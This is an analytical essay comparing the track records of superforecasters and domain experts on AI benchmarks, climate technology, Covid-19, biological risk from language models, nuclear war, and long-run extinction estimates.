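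AI watchers have a more mixed record on economic questions. They greatly underestimated revenue in 2025, but Todd, like most forecasters, was right about GDP and employment. Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting politics and diplomacy, so AI policy questions, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, could favor them over people who are better at forecasting benchmarks.

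### Could superforecasters have done better?

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores allow a rough comparison between AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's panel. By January 2025, AI Digest's respondents had forecast a score of 40% for the end of that year. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Most panelists, including superforecasters, therefore probably forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, even though the panelists had seven more months of evidence.

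They may have started from a lower figure, because OpenAI reported 24% for o3 but Epoch AI's own tests gave it no more than about 19%. Still, the 40% forecast for the end of 2025 was also right on Epoch AI's tests, so the information needed to forecast much better was available.

Several hundred volunteers, most with no reputation as forecasters, came within 20 points on every percentage-scored benchmark a year ahead, so it is hard to excuse the low benchmark forecasts by calling AI progress unpredictable. Their accuracy did depend heavily on recent news, though. On FrontierMath, the people who answered before o3 were about as far off as a forecast of no change made after it would have been, or further.

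## Forecasts of technologies other than AI

In the XPT, superforecasters overestimated how fast green hydrogen and carbon capture would develop. But in 2020, they were much too pessimistic about how soon a Covid-19 vaccine would be widely available. Their low forecasts for AI therefore don't look like part of a general bias against technology, though the evidence from other fields is limited.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

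Producers make green hydrogen by using renewable electricity to split water. Direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere with machines. These are the XPT's median forecasts for 2024, made in 2022, and the results that the Forecasting Research Institute reports:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
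| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost two thirds more than the median superforecaster expected, and more than twice what the median expert expected. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. These ratios exaggerate the error, because the actual amount captured was only 0.01 million tonnes, and a single large plant could have multiplied it many times over. The forecasts depended heavily on whether a few projects would open on time.

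On both questions superforecasters expected less progress than experts, as they had on the four AI questions. Their forecasts were closer than the experts' to the result on climate technology, but further from it on AI. If superforecasters are simply somewhat more cautious than experts about all technology, they will be more accurate only where progress falls short of the experts' expectations. The pattern has exceptions, such as LEAP's question on sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2040, where the superforecasters' forecast was nearly double the experts'.

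The gap could also exist because the experts expect too much of the fields they chose to work in. That would fit the hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts, but not the AI forecasts, where the experts expected too little.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes overestimating climate technology as a general finding, but the institute's summary gives figures only for green hydrogen and direct air capture, not for solar or wind power. Two questions are too few to establish a general pattern. Both technologies also depend on subsidies, energy prices and the cost of borrowing, so they may have fallen short of forecasts for the same reasons.

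### Covid-19 vaccines

In late May 2020, Good Judgment's forecasters gave only a 9% chance that a Covid-19 vaccine would be widely available before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). Britain gave its first dose of Pfizer's vaccine on 8 December 2020, and US regulators authorized the same vaccine within days. By the end of March the United States had distributed nearly 200 million doses. If that counts as widely available, the forecast's Brier score is

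(0.09 − 1)² = 0.83

which is about as bad as the LEAP experts' score for saying in 2025 that AI had a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027.

The forecast was understandable, since vaccines had normally taken years and many people thought even 18 months fanciful. But some forecasters saw that this time was different. One recalls in UnHerd telling friends in May 2020 that regulators would probably authorize a vaccine by the end of the year. In August the same forecaster published a detailed case for a fast timeline, with doses for 25 million Americans most likely around February 2021. The consulting firm McKinsey had also come to expect authorization by the end of the year. The May prediction is weaker evidence because it was recalled after the event, when people who had been wrong had little reason to write articles. The August forecast is better evidence, but it came almost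 three months after the superforecasters' 9%, when there was more news about the trials.

From July to September 2020, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu collected monthly forecasts from trained forecasters and from experts in vaccines and infectious disease. Even with the experts included, the combined forecast underestimated how quickly a COVID-19 treatment would succeed.

Superforecasters did better once vaccines existed and the uncertainty was about delivery. In December 2020, Good Judgment asked when the United States would have distributed enough doses for 100 million people. On 11 January 2021, superforecasters gave 77% to April or May and about 10% to February or March, which one of them called "aspirational at best". The country reached that level around 1 April, the boundary between the two periods. In February they forecast when 35 million people in Britain would have had a first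 dose, giving 55% to before May and 44% to May or June. Britain reached that number in early May, just after the period they thought more likely.

The two delivery forecasts covered about three months, close to the average for questions in the IARPA tournament, while the May 2020 forecast covered ten. The delivery forecasts could also be based on a known rate of production. The contrast may therefore have as much to do with the time horizon and available data as with anything about vaccines.

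### Other milestones

Superforecasters' published record on other technologies is patchy. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Post-Covid Reopening* (2022) scores the company's forecasts on nine questions about life returning to normal and, for four of those questions, compares the forecasts with media projections from the same time. The company is evaluating its own product, and media projections are a weak comparison because journalists and the people they quote seldom give probabilities and don't expect to be scored.

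The company's public questions from early 2021 included vaccines, elections, world GDP and working from home, but not space launches, electric vehicles or self-driving cars. They also came without scores. Neither source therefore offers a systematic score for superforecasters on technological milestones, so any assessment has to rely more than it should on a few vaccine forecasts. Hadshar acknowledged in the post on the XPT's AI forecasts that there was limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects.

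Good Judgment Open has resolved questions about energy, though anyone can join and most participants are not superforecasters. In *What will be the gigawatts (GW) of photovoltaic (PV) electrical capacity installed*, 53 people forecast how much solar capacity the world would install in 2023. Their final forecast was 70% for the correct range, 22% for lower ranges and 8% for a higher one. In *What will be the net change in China's coal-fired power capacity*, 24 people forecast the change for 2024, and their final forecast was 80% for the correct range.

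Those forecasts are good, but they are the last ones made on each question. The solar question stayed open until March 2024, two months after the end of the year it covered. By then forecasters mostly had to predict what an official report would show about past events, which is much easier than predicting in 2022 what a technology will cost in 2024.

A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms found that crowd probabilities generally matched how often events happened across 12 domains, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). It also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. A crowd can therefore be well calibrated overall but consistently too high or too low on one subject, as Metaculus was on AI benchmarks.

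### How well experts have forecast technology

Experts and professional futurists have a longer record of technology forecasts than superforecasters do. That record shows how hard technology is to forecast over longer horizons and whether forecasters usually expect too much or too little, though it can't show how superforecasters would have done.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight reviewers grade 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016) describes Kahn and Wiener's book as one of the most respected products of professional futurism in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested which features of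 a forecast were associated with accuracy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended that work to forecasts at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents on subjects ranging from population to space. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020.

| Study | Technology forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
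|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | It happened by 2000 | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | It happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128 | It happened close to the predicted date | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system existed by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

Much of the spread comes from how the studies graded forecasts. Fye and colleagues and Mullins counted a forecast as successful if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a 1990 prediction for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted any predicted technology that existed by 2020, however early it appeared. If someone in 1996 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but it would be wrong under the 30% rule because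 the window didn't open until about 2013.

Kott and Perconti were lenient in other ways too. They dropped forecasters' caveats, but they also left out vague predictions. They counted a technology if any advanced country had built and tested it or put it on sale, even if it wasn't widely used. The graders were ten senior scientists working for the US Army. One of the five sources was a war novel, and some sources contradicted each other. For example, one predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another predicted that no ground or air platform would have such a gun, so one of these predictions was bound to be right.

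Success rates are also hard to interpret without some idea of how bold the predictions were, because a futurist who predicted only small improvements to existing technology could score higher than one who made bolder predictions. Cold Takes credits the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov with getting about half of his long-range predictions right, and describes this as impressive because many were far from obvious. Luu puts the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%.

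Probabilities would help, and Kahn and Wiener came close to giving one. Suppose "very likely" meant 90% and 45 of their 100 innovations arrived in time. Their Brier score would be

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

That is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, so they were badly overconfident and expected too much.

Yet Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that when predicted events did happen, they were about as likely to come early as late. We can't tell from these results whether experts usually expect too much or too little, because the studies left out errors of both kinds and nobody knows which omission is larger. Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, so the average excludes overly optimistic predictions of things that never arrived. Kott and Perconti point out that the studies also did not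 count technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them, where forecasters expected too little.

The effect of a forecast's time horizon on its accuracy is also uncertain. In the study by Fye and colleagues, the success rate fell to 14% beyond ten years, but in Mullins's it was 34% at ten years and 36% beyond 20. The 30% rule may explain some of this, since it allows larger errors in longer-range forecasts. A forecast 30 years ahead can miss by nine years in either direction and still count as a success.

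Mullins also found that forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. The two groups differed in subject and era as well as method, so the gap can't be attributed to method alone. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, and many of the trend forecasts were about population, which changes slowly and is fairly easy to predict.

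In a fairer test, experts and models forecast the same things, and the models did better. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* describes the test, which compared expert surveys with four kinds of model that projected costs from either the passage of time or how much of a technology had been installed. The researchers checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019 for nuclear power, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make green hydrogen.

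### When does caution pay?

One explanation for the XPT results is that caution makes forecasts more accurate when companies have to build, finance and sell something, and less accurate when a laboratory only has to raise a benchmark score. Google raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3% by publishing one model, whereas capturing a million tonnes of carbon dioxide requires building plants. Forecasts of AI's economic effects also fit this explanation, since the cautious ones have been right about GDP and employment so far.

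Solar power is an exception, because experts greatly underestimated how fast it would get cheaper even though companies have to manufacture panels, ship them and connect them to a grid. Between 2008 and 2011, several groups of researchers asked experts what solar power would cost in 2030. By 2017–18 the price was already below the experts' median projections for 2030, according to *Future Prospects of Direct Air Capture Technologies*. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) describes this as part of a wider pattern in which energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. Forecasts also overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, but that kind of mistake was less common.

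Vaccines are another exception. The cautious forecast was wrong, even though the need for trials, a regulator's approval, factories and cold storage seems to justify caution.

The advice to be cautious when change is slow is also somewhat circular, because forecasters don't know beforehand which technologies will be slow and need a sign they can see at the time. Albright suggested one for computing, where forecasts had been much more accurate than in other fields. By 1967, computers had already been getting steadily better and cheaper, so people could extend the trend. Solar panels had a similar record of falling costs when the experts underestimated them. Direct air capture was still so small in 2022 that it had hardly any trend to extend. A steady trend would have been a reason for higher forecasts for solar power and AI benchmarks, and its absence a reason for more doubt about carbon capture.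 Looking for one would not have helped with vaccines, because no trend in earlier vaccine development pointed to one in under a year, and forecasters had to notice that the process had changed.

The studies consistently found information technology easier to forecast than other subjects. Albright judged about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the eight other fields. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for sensing, computing and communications, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. If steady trends make computing easy to forecast, it is odd that superforecasters did so badly on AI.

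Part of the answer is that neither study counted it as an error to expect too little progress. Under Albright's rule, a 1967 prediction that a computer would do something by 2000 was correct even if computers did it by 1980. A forecast of 12.7% on MATH, however, is counted as wrong when the actual score is 50.3%. This can't be the whole answer, because Fye and colleagues counted early arrivals as failures and still found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others. AI Digest's respondents also accurately forecast several benchmarks a year ahead.

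The XPT's questions for 2030 include the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of direct air capture, and the share of electricity that comes from solar and wind. The electricity question is the most useful for testing whether superforecasters underrate fast, steady trends in general or just progress in AI, because solar power has repeatedly grown faster than forecast. If the share ends up far above their median, they probably underrate such trends in general. If their median is about right, their low forecasts for AI benchmarks will look more like a mistake about AI.

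## Pandemic, biological and nuclear forecasts

Most catastrophes that people ask forecasters about have not happened, so there are few outcomes to score the forecasts against. COVID-19 is the main exception. Early in the pandemic, experts forecast it better than the public, and by 2021 crowds of practised forecasters were about as accurate as computer models. On biological and nuclear risk, superforecasters have usually given lower probabilities than experts. They came closer than experts on one biological question with a known answer, but there is little evidence so far about which group is right about nuclear war.

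### COVID-19

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. Most of the experts were statisticians or mathematical modelers. Nineteen were epidemiologists and one was a virologist. Everyone made four forecasts for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The researchers also looked separately at laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. These are the median forecasts:

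| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 |

(The last three outcomes are estimates, because nobody counted every infection.)

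The experts' medians were closest on all four questions, but their lead was much smaller on deaths than on fatality rates. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on fatality rates simply because they knew of early estimates. The experts' median for the year's death toll, which nobody could look up in April, was too low by a factor of 2.5, compared with 3 for numerate laypeople.

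A well-calibrated person's 75% ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, those of numerate laypeople 0.7 and those of laypeople overall 0.5. All the groups were overconfident, but the experts were the least so. Numeracy was therefore a poor substitute for knowing the subject, though it is not a good measure of forecasting skill either. Recchia and colleagues did not choose any of their laypeople for past accuracy, and they warn against concluding that experts would beat practised forecasters.

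Part of the trouble was that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Recchia and colleagues mention a German survey from mid-March 2020 in which the median estimate of deaths by the end of the year proved too low within 16 days. But in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts predicted more deaths than occurred.

Specialists in infectious disease made the same kind of mistake at first. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran 13 weekly surveys from February to May 2020, in which 41 disease modelers took part. At the start of each week, the modelers forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by the end of that week. In the first four surveys, their combined median forecast was on average 51% below the reported number, although they were forecasting only days ahead. In the other nine, the average difference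 was 2.5%, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average.

The modelers' combined 90% intervals contained the result every week, but their 80% intervals did much worse in March. For 29 March, the 80% interval's upper limit was 81,500 cases and the result was 139,061, according to Recchia and colleagues. Both findings can be true if a few very high forecasts stretched the 90% intervals. The modelers' median forecast for deaths was too low, but on 16 March they gave a 45% chance to more than 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year.

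In early May, the modelers and the Metaculus crowd both forecast that death toll, which was about 337,000 or 380,000, depending on the source. The modelers' median was 256,000, with an 80% interval from 118,000 to 1.2 million. The Metaculus median was 197,000, with an interval from 120,000 to 460,000. The modelers' median was closer to the actual toll, but the generalists on Metaculus gave a much narrower interval that still contained it. Which forecast was better depends on how much a scoring rule rewards precision. Recchia and colleagues also cite evidence that Metaculus forecasters beat disease modelers on several other COVID-19 questions.

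### Crowds against models in 2021

*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) compared human forecasts of weekly US Covid-19 cases and deaths, made two or three weeks ahead, with those of 46 computer models. The human forecasts came from 323 members of Good Judgment Open and 68 members of Metaculus between January and June 2021, when forecasters had a year of data to work with. Individual people did slightly worse than individual models, but the combined human forecast was about as accurate as the combined model forecast. Adding the human forecasts to the models improved predictions of cases but not of deaths.

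*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (2022) reports error sizes for what appears to be the same set of surveys, so the two papers should count as one test. The crowd's median forecast of deaths was off by 7% on average, compared with 10% for the models. Both were off by about a third on cases. Six questions of each kind are too few to show much about which was more accurate. Cases and deaths were falling for most of the period, so the crowd didn't have to forecast another rapid initial rise.

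European results were different, with human crowds in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom beating the models on cases but losing to them on deaths, according to the summary in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, self-described experts and non-experts did better together than either group did alone. The experts' error score on cases was 6% worse than the whole crowd's. Part of that gap could be due to group size, since a typical forecast combined predictions from eight experts and eleven non-experts. The whole crowd was also overconfident, as its 90% intervals for cases contained the result only 69% of the time.

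Most members of these crowds were not superforecasters. Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment to publish forecasts by superforecasters, as its *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes. In one undated set on Good Judgment's site, they gave a 99% chance to more than 540,000 US deaths by 31 March 2021. That was correct, but if they made the forecast in the last days of March, they already knew most of the answer. There seems to be no published set of scored questions that superforecasters and epidemiologists answered at the same time. The COVID-19 results therefore support pooling the judgments of practised generalists, but they provide much less evidence about superforecasters in particular, whose best-known early forecast, on vaccines, was far too pessimistic.

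### Biological risk from language models

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of whether language models could make a human-caused epidemic more likely. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%.

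Participants then gave new estimates assuming various hypothetical advances in AI. One was that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems with experiments. Under that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, five times the original figure. The generalists' estimates followed much the same pattern.

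Most participants did not expect AI to do that well on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, only months after the survey. Experts and superforecasters both expected it far too late, so this result doesn't show which group forecast better. Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress on other benchmarks, but this test was in the experts' own subject.

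Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their estimate of the risk should now be 1.5%, but a later survey casts doubt on that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, although o3 had matched the virologists months before. The two surveys had different participants, so the result doesn't mean that anyone went back on an earlier answer. Still, people may raise their estimates more when they imagine a striking result than when they actually see one.

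### A laboratory trial with a clear result

The later survey also asked about a randomized trial whose results were not yet known. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. About half could use the internet, and the rest could use language models as well. Forecasters predicted what percentage of each group would complete all three:

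| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Superforecasters were closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. People who know how to do laboratory work may forget how hard it is for beginners, though the survey didn't test that explanation.

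The groups were small, and the differences between their forecasts were not statistically significant. But when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest more than 75% of the time, so the order is fairly likely to be real.

Most of the superforecasters' lead came from their forecasts of how many novices would succeed with just the internet, without AI. The two groups expected similar effects from language models. The superforecasters' medians imply that the models would raise the success rate by 8 percentage points, and the virologists' medians imply 10. For the internet-only forecast, a sensible base rate for beginners attempting difficult work was probably more useful than knowing virology.

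The trial was also too small to give a precise estimate of AI's effect. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. But their 16% forecast for the group with language models was almost certainly too high. If the true success rate had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about 0.4%.

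Forecasters had therefore underestimated AI's performance on a written virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory. As with hydrogen and carbon capture, the lower forecast for the laboratory was more accurate because progress was disappointing.

After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts would be a better test of their views on AI, because all the forecasters now know how novices did in 2025.

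### Nuclear war

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar study of nuclear risk, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. To get a range of views, the researchers asked potential participants to suggest two people who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would not.

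The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1% and the median member of the public 10%. The public also gave the highest estimates and superforecasters the lowest on many of the XPT's other questions about risk.

The median superforecaster spent about 13 hours on the two surveys, compared with about seven and a half for the median expert, so lack of effort doesn't explain the superforecasters' low figure. The subject is also close to what they are known for, since wars and negotiations between states were the core of the IARPA tournament, but the time horizon and the rarity of the event are new. People who worry about nuclear war are probably more likely to make a career of preventing it, which could raise the experts' median even if each of them is a careful forecaster.

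The groups also disagreed about events that might lead to a nuclear war. Experts gave a 5% chance to violent conflict between Russia and NATO, and superforecasters gave 1.8%. The median participant thought such a conflict would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The Russia–NATO question resolves in 2030, as do others about the spread of nuclear weapons and fighting between nuclear powers, and some further questions resolve in 2026. Forecasts on these questions can be scored much sooner than those on the 2045 question, although several of these events also have low probabilities.

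### When nothing happens

The XPT included shorter-term questions about nuclear and biological weapons, and some have now resolved "no". Almost everyone expected this, so these results are weak evidence of forecasting skill.

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance in the next three years and another gives it 5%. If nothing happens, their Brier scores are

0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.05² = 0.0025

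The first forecaster's score is better by 0.0024. If an ordinary political event didn't happen, someone who had given it a 30% chance would beat someone who had said 40% by 0.07, about 29 times as much.

The outcome is weak evidence about who understood the risk, too. The first forecaster gave a 99% chance to three quiet years, and the second gave 95%. The likelihood ratio is

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

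so the odds that the first forecaster is right rise by about 4%. Someone who began by trusting the two equally would now favor the first by 51% to 49%. Had the catastrophe happened, the ratio would have been five to one the other way.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the 1% forecaster would take 73 independent questions of this kind, all resolving "no". A single catastrophe would cancel the evidence from 39 "no" results. Even if 1% is the correct probability for every question, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 73 events will occur.

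The medians in the nuclear study were also 1% for superforecasters and 5% for experts, so if the world reaches 2045 without a nuclear catastrophe, the odds that the superforecasters were right rather than the experts will rise by the same 4%. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a difference of four percentage points in the probability of an event that kills 10 million people amounts to 400,000 expected deaths.

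The XPT's actual forecasts were even closer together. One question asked whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives median forecasts of 1.5% for superforecasters, 2% for nuclear experts and 2% for the public. Only four nuclear experts answered. No such attack occurred, so superforecasters beat the experts by less than 0.0002 in Brier score, and the odds that theirs was the better forecast rose by half a percent.

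The participants disagreed about the base rate for nuclear use. Some counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one use of nuclear weapons in 77 years, which implies a chance of about 2.8% between the end of the tournament and the end of 2024. Counting them as two raises it to 5.6%. Others treated the Second World War as an exception and used a base rate of zero. Two years without nuclear use would be unsurprising under any of these base rates.

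Forecasts about biological weapons differed a little more. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that biorisk experts expected 3.4 attacks by 2050 that would each kill at least 1,000 people, while superforecasters expected two. If the expected attacks are spread evenly over the years, the experts' forecast implies a 77% chance of none by the end of 2024, and the superforecasters' forecast implies 86%. None occurred, which favors the superforecasters by about 11%, or less if the experts expected most of the attacks later, as technology improved.

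Superforecasters expected more of the deadliest attacks than experts did, the reverse of the usual order. The experts' median forecast was zero attacks killing more than 100,000 people, while the superforecasters' medians for attacks by states and by other groups added up to about 0.19. Yet experts gave a higher probability than superforecasters did to an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular causes, or that the experts may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the first explanation is right, a good score on bioweapons questions, even one based on decades of results, would be weak evidence that a group's estimate of the overall risk is accurate.

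Bolder forecasts are easier to check. In a 2005 survey, 79 specialists in nuclear proliferation and national security gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, as Williams and colleagues recount. No attack took place. That outcome favors a forecast of 1% over the median forecast by a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24. This is modest evidence even after a decade, and the survey predates superforecasters.

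## Whether short-run accuracy predicts views on long-run AI risk

Forecasts of catastrophe can take decades to check, so researchers have looked for an indirect way to decide whose estimates to believe. If the people who forecast best on questions that resolve within a year or two also agree with one another about the long run, their record would be a reason to adopt their view. Sarma and colleagues hope for something similar with AI, and propose frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away that would give more weight to the best forecasters. They call extending this method to distant questions an open problem.

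In the XPT, short-run accuracy had almost no relation to people's estimates of long-run risk, but the test could easily have missed a moderate relation.

### Estimates for 2100

The XPT's organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. For AI, they counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. These median forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar, and an interview with Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

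| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

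(In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts are specialists in that risk.)

Karger had wondered whether experts would give higher numbers for everything, perhaps because they are worse at handling small probabilities. The last row counts against that. The two groups agreed about risks with a long record to work from, such as asteroids, but disagreed about AI and nuclear weapons, which lack such a record.

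The choice between the groups can change a practical conclusion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the XPT's forecasts of biological catastrophe, which it treats as probably the best in existence. Its results depend heavily on which group's forecasts it uses, as Luisa Rodriguez pointed out to Karger in the interview. Karger advised trying both and being uncertain if the answer changes.

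Karger also warned that the truth need not lie between the two groups' views. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join a long tournament, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real. Their absence would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Some of the individual answers were also poor. According to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, between five and eight superforecasters gave a probability of exactly zero on each of four extinction questions, and they accounted for at least two thirds of all the zeros. Nobody can be completely certain about the next 80 years, so people who forecast elections well can evidently still be careless with very small probabilities.

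### The comparison with short-run accuracy

Once 38 of the XPT's questions had answers, the organizers checked whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The institute also divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared each group's median risk estimates for 2100, with 95% confidence intervals from resampling. Estimates did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy. Each group had only about 42 of the 169 participants, so the comparison is useful for detecting a large or irregular pattern but could miss a subtler one.

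Both comparisons use accuracy over all the resolved questions, including those on weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's summary gives no separate correlation between accuracy on the AI questions and views on risk. That correlation would be more relevant to AI risk, but it would be easy to misread because the experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to both rapid AI progress and AI catastrophe. Pooling the two groups would therefore tend to link accuracy on AI with worry, even if the more accurate forecasters were no more worried than others in their own group. A fair test would compare people within each group, but the XPT had only about 30 AI specialists. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant.

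Before the results were in, Karger expected a "muddy picture". The team had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference between their median forecasts on short-run questions. This limits what can be learned from later scoring, because if both groups make the same predictions for 2024, events that year can't prove either group right. Accuracy and worry could still be correlated if, say, careless people were both less accurate and more worried, but that correlation would be a result about carelessness rather than about AI.

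Karger argues that people who disagree so much about 2100 agree about 2024 because short-run questions cover narrow indicators, while long-run risk also depends on how societies regulate and use the technology. The start of an exponential curve is also hard to distinguish from a flat line. In their 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues favor a different explanation. They found that people with strong fears about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when they were less likely to be embarrassed by their scores. But unbiased forecasters would produce the same pattern if they thought the danger would come from AI far more capable than anything available in 2024.

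Not all forecasters with excellent records share the superforecasters' low estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The XPT superforecasters' 2.13% was for AI killing at least 10% of humanity, which a takeover might not do, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Samotsvety's forecasters have a particular interest in AI, which may have made them more worried or better informed.

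### Predicting what other people will say

An earlier XPT result seemed to support low estimates. Participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. According to Hadshar, the top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole.

The prizes for questions about years after 2030 depended on how well people predicted others' forecasts, which is a different skill from predicting events. The true risk did not affect the score. If the true risk is 20% but everyone else says 1%, the person who predicts that they will say 1% scores best.

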